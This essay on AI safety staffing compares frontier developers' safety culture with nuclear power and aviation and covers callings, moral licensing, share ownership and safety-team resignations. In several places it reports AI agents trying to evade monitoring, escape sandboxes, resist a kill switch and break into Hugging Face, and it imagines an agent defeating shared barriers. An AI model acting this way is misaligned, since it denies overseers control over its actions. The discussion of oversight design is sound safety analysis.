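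Frontier developers can also choose from large pools, so the Zambian result gives them some reason to think that high salaries won't fill their safety teams with people who don't care. Neither experiment tested whether recruits would contradict an employer. A health worker who visits more families is doing what the government wants. Someone hired for talent and ambition might write excellent evaluations for years and still back down when a manager objects to one.

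### What a calling costs

Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers for *The call of the wild*, then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Zookeepers have low pay and few chances of promotion, and many feel they were meant for the work. Those with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their jobs. They were also more willing to sacrifice pay, time and comfort, and more likely to see the work as a moral duty.

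In an interview for BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson said that keepers with a stronger calling had lower salaries, and suggested that managers might pay them less because they know the keepers won't quit. Besley and Ghatak's model would predict this, but the survey can't show that managers do it deliberately. Thompson and Bunderson also acknowledged in a later review, *Research on Work as a Calling…and How to Make It Matter* (2018), that their pay comparison was an afterthought. They cited another study, of a wider group, in which people who were living out a calling earned more.

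Most research on callings is more positive. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 studies and found that people with callings tend to be more satisfied and find more meaning, especially at work. Most of these studies show only a correlation, and satisfaction may also produce a sense of calling. The evidence on performance is weaker still. Thompson and Bunderson found only studies in which people rated their own work.

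Exploitation of the kind zookeepers face is more likely at non-profits and government institutes than at frontier developers, where researchers are well paid. Non-profits and institutes compete for the same people with smaller budgets and may come to rely on staff who will work weekends for the cause. At the developers, employees who believe the work is too important to leave may instead put up with decisions that would make someone with an ordinary attachment to the job quit.

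People with callings can also be poor judges of their own position. Thompson and Bunderson described a study of music students in which those with a stronger calling judged their own talent less accurately and were less willing to listen to discouraging career advice. A safety researcher could similarly keep believing that staying at a company does good long after the evidence suggests otherwise.

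But the zookeepers also held their zoos to a higher standard. Thompson told BYU News that when such people disagree with managers, they feel "moral outrage" and can become a persistent source of trouble for management. Such outrage is a large part of what the public needs from a safety team, as long as it comes with evidence that an outsider could check.

### Moral licensing

Another worry is moral licensing, in which people who think of themselves as good allow themselves to behave worse. In Benoît Monin and Dale Miller's original experiments (2001), people who had first shown that they were not prejudiced were more likely to make a discriminatory hiring choice. If the same holds in AI safety, staff at a company known for caution might feel entitled to cut a corner because they have already done so much good.

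The theory of moral licensing is popular, but attempts to repeat the experiments have found either a smaller effect or no reliable effect. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes three new versions of a well-known study in which writing about one's own good qualities had reduced donations to charity. None of the three, which had samples of 105, 150 and 940 people, confirmed the result. Xiao, Li and Au (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's work to a plan that reviewers had approved beforehand. The reviewers' report, published by Peer Community In Registered Reports, is titled *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. An earlier large replication had found an effect, but it was smaller than the original.

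*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated a random sample of published studies, rather than famous ones, online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 findings in the sample, 73 per cent had shown licensing in the original studies. In the replications, 8 per cent showed licensing, 20 per cent showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and the rest showed no effect. These results come from conference slides, and the sample left out studies that needed people to meet in person.

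That omission may matter. In a preprint, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants in total. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found a moderate effect when other people were watching (0.51 standard deviations) and none when nobody was (−0.01). If they are right, people may take more liberties after behaving well, but only when others have seen them do so. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, had made similar corrections to older data without separating the two situations. One method left a small effect and the other left none.

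None of these experiments involved safety staff or important professional decisions. They give little support to the claim that working for a good cause makes people careless. A reputation for caution could still do harm if regulators and colleagues check a trusted team's work less closely.

### Recruitment through effective altruism

Many AI safety staff came to the field through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has long recommended work on the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of the safety research done outside AI companies. Several of Anthropic's early investors and staff also had ties to the movement. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many safety staff would call themselves effective altruists, and some who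 share the movement's concerns avoid the label.

The movement took the dangers of advanced AI seriously years before most universities or governments did, and the field would probably be much smaller without its money and recruits. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, it also solved a matching problem, because an employer could be fairly confident that someone who had given up another career to work on AI risk cared about the mission.

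The same matching gives people similar blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a safety argument. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all miss it because of an assumption they learned from the same books and friends, the chance is still 20 per cent, and the second and third reviews only make people more confident in the argument.

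A widely shared assumption is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it first. People who reject this assumption are unlikely to apply to a frontier developer. Broad support for a company's strategy among its safety staff is therefore weak evidence that the strategy is right. An evaluator and a developer's employee who belong to the same circle are also likely to reach similar conclusions, even if both are honest.

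Shared values did not prevent a failure in effective altruism's finances, though the case did not concern AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Many people in the movement had trusted him partly because he seemed to share their mission, whereas a professional auditor with no interest in his aims would have asked for the accounts.

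### Shares in the company

Most frontier developers pay employees partly in shares. This gives safety staff a conflict of interest, because a finding that delays a launch may reduce their own wealth. If an evaluator has $1 million in shares and a report would lower the company's value by 3 per cent, publishing it would cost the evaluator $30,000. For this reason, American rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit.

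Owning shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster that becomes public could cost the company much more than a delay. But it rewards only safety that investors notice. A shareholder loses nothing from a danger that stays hidden until after the shares are sold, or that harms only people who cannot sue.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how hard it is to separate money from mission. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Their letter complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". For a non-profit with a duty to humanity, that could in principle be true. The employees had respectable reasons to object, because the board had explained very little and many of them thought Altman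 was essential to the mission. But they were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt, so their signatures alone don't show which reason mattered to them.

Charitable pledges complicate the conflict of interest at Anthropic. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. People who plan to give their shares to charity still have a reason to want a high share price, and that reason may be harder to resist because it feels unselfish. If some of the money goes to organisations that evaluate frontier models, those organisations will have an interest in the price too.

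A developer could remove most of this conflict by giving the people who test models and write system cards cash, or shares in a fund that invests in many companies, instead of its own shares. It would have to pay them as much as their colleagues, or the most independent jobs would go to people who couldn't get better ones. Employees who already hold shares in the company could sell them on fixed dates chosen long in advance. At a minimum, a system card could state whether its authors own shares in the company, much as medical journals require researchers to disclose payments from drug companies.

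### Three resignations

People who joined for a mission may resign publicly when they lose faith in their employer. Three who did so in 2026 gave quite different reasons.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team. In a letter to colleagues that he made public on 9 February, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he was thinking of studying poetry. He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular wrong. His letter doesn't mention the pause pledge, and the news that it had been dropped came two weeks later.

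Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, which was more about the company's incentives than about catastrophic risk. She worried that a company dependent on advertising would have a growing incentive to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, whatever rules it began with. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she proposed independent oversight with real power over the use of personal data, and other ways to pay for the service.

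Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he went before his shares had vested, so leaving cost him money. That sacrifice suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right, because people have also given up a great deal for mistaken beliefs.

Of the three, Hitzig's explanation was the most useful to outsiders, because she identified a decision, explained how it could lead to harm and suggested remedies. Sharma's letter may have been just as heartfelt, but a regulator who read it would not have known what to investigate. People who resign over a mission choose what to explain and whom to tell, whereas auditors have less choice. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must announce it within days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the auditor must state whether the company's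 version is correct. A similar rule for heads of safety would help the public tell whether someone left because of a dispute about a dangerous model, exhaustion or a better offer.

If a company weakens its commitments, the staff who cared most about them are likely to resign first. The remaining team may be calmer and easier to manage, and its next report may contain fewer objections for reasons unrelated to the model.

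### Where no rule requires scrutiny

In a young field, a sense of mission has a great advantage over duty because it can motivate people to do safety work before any rule requires it. When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 in early 2023, no law or professional standard required anyone to check whether the model could copy itself to other computers or acquire money. A small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions for these abilities because its members thought somebody should. The team later became METR, and governments and companies have since adopted similar tests.

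Rules will continue to lag behind the models. An employer can put in a contract only the tests it has already thought of, and a manager can't easily tell a thorough search for an unknown danger from a superficial one, since either may find no problems. Employers therefore have no good substitute for staff who want to know whether such dangers exist.

Commitment to a company's mission can make safety staff more eager to learn whether a model is safe but less willing to publish what they find. The evaluator who found the nerve-agent fault may have found it only because she cared enough to try one more phrasing late in the evening. A developer can support that kind of search, for example by reserving a fifth of its evaluators' time for tests that no manager has requested. But it should decide in advance that the results go into the system card, so that evaluators don't have to weigh disclosure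 against the company's lead over its rivals each time they find something.

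## Staffing and safety culture compared with nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. On 3 October 2026, the week he resigned, The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He agreed with other former employees that AI companies were not careful enough, but he thought the problem went deeper than rules or laws. After three and a half years, he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. According to the long extracts that Mowshowitz published, Robinson had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing.

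### The essay and the replies

Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He said the company sprints from one launch to the next and relies on releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards, an approach called "iterative deployment". He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. His examples were the Hugging Face incident and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

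He said developers should use the safety expertise that other industries already have. He also said scientists should find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, before developers build much more capable systems.

Former OpenAI safety lead David Robinson explained redundancy in an NPR interview by saying that if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other safeguards should still prevent a disaster (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). At American airlines, when a mistake in a repair could endanger the aircraft, a qualified person other than the mechanic must inspect the work, and the mechanic's supervisor cannot overrule the inspector.

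OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A spokesperson also told Reuters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). OpenAI had done both that autumn. Neither statement addresses Robinson's point about who works at OpenAI.

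Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's critique, that safety engineering from other fields had not taken root in AI, "substantial and correct". He had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). But he did not accept the full charge of a broken culture, because he thought that practices adequate for the models of 2025 were no longer adequate for those of 2026, and that every organisation had to improve.

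Robinson is not a programmer or a data scientist. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a link between the teams that build the models and the informed public, and considers him fairly reliable because he arrived sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers. His job let him see what every safety team reported before a launch, but showed him less about how engineers ran a test at night. Some readers were less generous and wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they had sold. This would be useful, but it would not affect whether OpenAI employs anyone who has run a reactor.

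### Where the staff come from and how long they stay

His carefully worded remark about colleagues is one person's testimony about one company. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI does not hire such experts and that, to his knowledge, neither do Anthropic or Google. This is also an impression, and outsiders can't check it because frontier developers don't appear to publish the previous occupations of their safety staff.

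OpenAI has at least once used the kind of specialist Robinson found missing. In 2022 it published a hazard analysis of Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. The lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, had previously worked on the safety of systems including nuclear power plants, and Achiam was one of her co-authors. The paper adapted the methods of older safety fields, in which engineers list each hazard, estimate its severity and likelihood, and decide what to do about it. Robinson joined the following year. If he never met anyone similar, the company had probably brought in this expertise for a project rather than keeping it on its permanent staff.

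Short tenure at OpenAI is partly a result of rapid growth. The company had roughly 770 employees in November 2023. If it has 5,000 now, only about 15 per cent of the staff would have been there for three years even if all 770 had stayed. Robinson's stay was not long by ordinary standards, since the median American employee in January 2024 had been with the same employer for 3.9 years.

Growth does not explain everything, because some developers retain staff better than others. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. These figures cover all kinds of employees. The best-known figure for safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful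 AI had left (Nolan, 2025), reducing their number from about 30 to 16. Kokotajlo had himself left in protest, but the departures he described included several well-known researchers, and OpenAI could easily have published a different count if his was wrong.

Many of those who leave go to another frontier developer. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, moved to Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had split three years of research between the two companies, according to Fortune (2026). These moves spread knowledge among the developers but bring in little from outside. A team can also lose the people who know why a safeguard exists. For example, an engineer may switch off a slow network check because everyone who remembers the escape that prompted it now works for a competitor.

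### Safety culture and whether it prevents accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. Their 1991 book, INSAG-4, defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

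INSAG-4 assigns duties to three groups. Those who set policy must declare that safety comes first, fund safety work and arrange regular reviews of it. Managers must define who is responsible for what, check that people are competent, and reward and punish in ways that support safety. Everyone else needs a questioning attitude, a rigorous approach and the habit of telling others what they know. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what to do if it happened.

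A company full of people sincerely concerned about safety would still fail to meet the definition if managers rewarded only those who launched on time. But the definition leaves open how significant an issue is. Engineers at a reactor mostly agree that a loss of cooling water is serious, whereas employees of a frontier developer may disagree about whether an agent that looks for a way out of its test environment is a warning or a nuisance.

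Researchers usually measure "safety climate", the priority that employees say safety gets where they work. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only −0.14 for individuals' own perceptions. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, separated studies by whether climate or injuries came first. An organisation's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, but past injuries predicted climate slightly better, at −0.29. Part of the link therefore comes from injuries affecting climate, because people who have seen colleagues get hurt think less of their employer's safety.

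A correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injuries is modest. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 58 of every 100 organisations with a below-average climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 42 of every 100 with an above-average climate. This information is useful, but a regulator could not use a climate survey to predict which company will have the next accident. Management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the parts of climate that Beus and colleagues examined.

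These studies mostly count injuries such as falls, cuts and burns, but rare disasters can have other causes. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that the company had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. A developer could make the same mistake if it counted how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests and concluded from this that its test environments are secure.

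Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites about safety culture and compared the answers with official measures of plant performance. Sites with better survey scores also tended to perform better in the same period, but the link with later performance was less clear. No one seems to have published a similar survey of a frontier AI developer. Such a survey would be cheap, and its results would be more informative if an outside body ran it and promised not to show managers individual answers.

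### Licensed operators and peer review in nuclear power

The people at the controls of an American reactor hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Candidates normally need at least three years of power-plant experience, and then take their employer's accredited training programme, which often lasts more than a year. The NRC's examination has a written part and an operating test, in which candidates walk through the plant and handle simulated emergencies with a crew. The licence lasts six years and is valid only for the named plant. Operators must keep working regular shifts, pass an operating test every year and take a written examination every two years.

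The licence also authorises operators to shut down the reactor without a manager's permission if they believe it is in danger, although a day without output may cost the owner a million dollars or more. Colleagues are unlikely to treat a shutdown as insubordination, because they have rehearsed it in training and know who has the authority.

Licences protect the public from incompetent operators but do little about a badly run plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team of perhaps 20 people, some on loan from other plants, spends about two weeks at a site. They watch crews in the simulator and the control room, follow maintenance work and talk to staff at all levels. They tell the chief executive what needs to improve and give the plant a grade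 from 1 to 5.

INPO doesn't publish the grades it gives nuclear plants, but utility chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities knew that one more accident anywhere might close all their plants.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO helped to remove the utility's top executives only after the shutdown, when it sent a severe letter to the utility's board. Peer review and government inspection both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

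Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and owners earned more from reactors that kept running.

Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers depend on each other's safety, since a catastrophe at one would probably bring severe restrictions on all. But the developers compete fiercely, whereas most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could lend an engineer to another company without helping a rival. A Google DeepMind engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would almost certainly learn something commercially useful. AI inspectors would therefore need to come mainly from outside evaluators and other industries, or agree not to work for a competitor for some time.

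### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the other airlines never heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many did not trust it because it could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

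Anyone involved in a flight can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). At least two analysts, usually retired pilots or air traffic controllers, read it and may telephone the reporter with questions. If the report describes an urgent danger, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it. They then cut off the part of the form with the reporter's name and send that part back to the reporter with a date stamp, so that NASA no longer knows who wrote the report. They remove any other details that could identify someone and add the text to a public database that researchers and airlines can search.

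The date stamp lets the pilot prove when they sent the report. If the FAA discovers the violation another way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as they sent the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and they have had no other in the past five years. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976. Readers can learn from them what can go wrong, but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

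Frontier developers have plenty of incidents to report to such a system. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to evade monitoring, escape a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or get around other limits. The companies publish some of these. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about certain threats and vulnerabilities. But in each case the company decides what to send. An employee who sees a near miss that the company considers unimportant has nowhere to report it without becoming a whistleblower.

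A system modelled on ASRS could fill that gap, but it would need some changes. A report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but a report from inside a developer is much easier to trace. To protect the reporter's identity, the analysts would have to delay some reports, combine them with others or publish only the lesson. Developers would also have to promise, as the FAA did, not to punish people for reporting their own mistakes, or a regulator would have to require that promise.

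### Sorting error from recklessness

No organisation can promise never to punish anyone, because some conduct is reckless. A just culture gives people reason to trust that they will not lose their jobs over an honest mistake. The best-known method for telling honest mistakes from reckless conduct is a series of questions that the psychologist James Reason published in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The table gives a simplified version.

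| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the harm? | Sabotage, probably a matter for the police | Go on |
| Did drink or drugs, taken without a medical reason, impair the person? | Misconduct | Go on |
| Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? | If the procedure was clear and workable, possibly reckless; if not, the system caused the violation | Go on |
| Would colleagues with similar training probably have done the same? | An honest error | Check training and experience; if they were adequate, possibly negligent |
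| Has the person made similar errors before? | Retraining or a different job | No action against the person |

Suppose an engineer starts an overnight test of an AI agent and forgets to block its internet access, and the agent messages strangers. Company rules require a second person to check the network settings before any such test, and the engineer knowingly skipped this check.

The engineer intended no harm and was sober, so blame depends on whether the rule was workable. If the only other person who could do the check was asleep in another time zone, the company had written a rule its staff could not follow. If managers had also praised a colleague for finishing a test early without the check, punishing this engineer would teach everyone to hide the next case. But if a qualified colleague sat at the next desk and everyone else had been asking for the check, skipping it looks reckless.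 In both cases the company needs to find out why the test could start without the check, because an automatic block could have prevented it from running until someone had confirmed the settings.

Managers who apply these questions may be judging their own failure. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies accidents, has argued that who draws the line between error and recklessness matters more than where they draw it. Decisions also look more careless in hindsight. A panel that included someone from outside the team would reduce both problems.

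### How frontier developers compare

| | Nuclear power (United States) | Airlines (United States) | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Normally three years in power plants before an operator's licence | Usually 1,500 flying hours for an airline pilot | No minimum; Robinson was a veteran at OpenAI after three and a half years |
| Staff origins | The navy, engineering schools, promotion within the plant | Military and civilian flight training, certified mechanics | Mostly machine learning, software and policy |
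| Independence | Quality staff must be free from pressure over cost and schedule | The mechanic's supervisor cannot overrule the inspector | No general rule; safety and research share an executive at OpenAI |
| Power to stop | A licensed operator can shut down the reactor | Captain and dispatcher must both judge the flight safe | Mainly executives; authority over a running test is often unclear from outside |
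| Near misses | Reports to the NRC and shared lessons through INPO | Confidential reports to NASA | Company reports; no confidential system for the industry |

American nuclear rules require that people who check quality have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. These people work for the plant's owner but can still be independent, depending on whom they report to and who can take away their budget.

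OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved safety teams. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before it was a year old. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time and that safety culture had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

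In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. He said in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, but he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. His close colleague Rosie Campbell soon left too, partly because he had gone, according to Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. The commentary site Future Humanism reports that a third group, the mission alignment team, created in 2024, ended in early 2026. Achiam had led it before he became chief futurist. In July OpenAI placed its remaining safety teams under the executive who also runs research.

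A safety team's work can continue after the team is dissolved. OpenAI moved many members of its dissolved teams to other groups, and a researcher who sits beside the engineers training a model may notice more than one in a separate department. But a team in which the head of research sets everyone's priorities, pay and deadlines would fail the nuclear industry's test of independence. Repeated reorganisation also makes it hard for outsiders to learn who is now responsible for a dissolved team's duties.

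Aviation offers an easier comparison for the power to stop work. Before a scheduled American airline flight leaves, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign a release, and each may sign only if they think the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher follows the weather and fuel from an office and, unlike the captain, is not trying to get home. An AI developer could likewise require two signatures before a hazardous test, one from the engineer who wants to run it and one from someone with no stake in the results. Either signer could stop the test later by giving a short written reason.

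### Differences between companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while the other five received a D− or lower. For existential safety, which concerns preparation for catastrophic failures of control, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, and six of the nine failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports overall scores of 2.66 out of 4.3 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

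Seven outside reviewers graded the nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that only five of the companies completed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

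The index, like the institute's 2025 comparison of whistleblowing policies, measures what companies disclose more than what their staff do. The survey had 16 questions about whistleblowing policies and three about internal deployments, in which a company uses a model before any customer can. Days after the index appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several developers, thinks that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that its technical staff show more sense of responsibility than others. He still considers the culture "woefully insufficient" and has met employees there who expect to muddle through because they are better run than their rivals. This is an informal impression from someone with strong views, but it matches the index on which company is ahead and how far it still falls short. An INPO inspector would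 regard those employees' expectation as a fault in itself, because complacency is common in plants that have had several good years.

### Whether AI is enough like a reactor

Robinson's comparison depends on the claims that developers should adopt working habits that have proved effective at nuclear plants and airlines, and that these habits would make AI about as safe as flying. The case for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

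Nuclear engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate how a reactor will respond if a pump stops, and they design most reactors so that the reaction slows when the core overheats. A plant may run for 60 years with the same basic design, so a lesson from its second year is still useful in its fortieth. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months, and nobody can calculate from a model's parameters how it will behave in a new situation. If staff were licensed to work on one model, as reactor operators are licensed for one plant, the model might be replaced before they finished training.

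Robinson said on The Ezra Klein Show that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, and that the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. This limits what he can expect from experts in other industries. An aviation specialist could improve how OpenAI contains a test, but has no established method for finding out whether a model intends to cooperate.

Redundancy also gives less protection against an AI agent that can look for gaps. Backup barriers can fail together if they share a weakness, as when reviewers have the same blind spot. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. An AI agent could cause such a failure deliberately, for example by finding one password that opens every barrier, and it can try thousands of times. Developers may therefore have as much to learn from computer security and prison management,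 where people plan against an intelligent opponent, as from nuclear power.

Mowshowitz concluded that Robinson was asking for what the industry had needed six months earlier. He argued that robust conventional safety would be a great improvement but would not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Robinson also wants new science before anyone builds much more capable systems, so the two differ mainly over how bad a failure could be. Mowshowitz describes Robinson as not much worried about human extinction, while Robinson told NPR that he worries most about losing control of AI, though he thinks it is still a little way off.

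People can adopt conventional safety practices before they fully understand a technology. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, there were no licensed operators and hardly any nuclear engineers. The team raised the power in small steps and compared each measurement with their predictions. They had an automatic control rod, another that a man with an axe could release by cutting a rope, and three people standing above the reactor with a chemical that would stop the reaction. Fermi could use theory to work out when to stop. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory, which is a reason to take smaller steps and have more backups in AI.

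Caution can also cause harm. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made reactors so expensive that utilities burned more coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents. If developers applied nuclear procedures to every chatbot, they would delay useful products to prevent small harms. They would do better to reserve these procedures for test runs and systems that could cause serious damage, just as airlines require a second inspection for a repaired wing flap but not for a broken reading lamp.

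### Learning by releasing

Defenders of iterative deployment say that people could not have learned what they now know about AI risks without releasing systems. Users try things that no tester thought of. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, called iterative deployment "a massive success" and added that if scaling models much further has now become too dangerous, iterative deployment is how people found out. Aviation and nuclear power also learned from failures, often deadly ones. Robinson himself says iterative deployment worked for chatbots.

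Learning from errors after launch works only if the errors are survivable. A chatbot that gives bad advice can harm the person who follows it, but the company can then correct it for everyone else. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that each launch has a 1 per cent chance of a failure nobody can reverse. Over 12 launches, the number for which Robinson oversaw reports, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 11 per cent, and any lesson from it would come too late. The same method can therefore be sensible for one generation of models and reckless for the next.

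Releasing a model in stages also does nothing about accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face breach. The equivalent for internal work would be to give agents more access only after they have behaved well with less, and to have someone outside the project approve each increase.

Brundage now regrets helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment". He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. He objects to launching a product with faults the company already knows about, which speeds up sales without speeding up learning. A developer could apply this distinction by listing, before each launch, the known faults that remain and what it expects to learn from users that it could not learn from further testing. If it can name several faults but nothing it expects to learn, it should fix the faults first.
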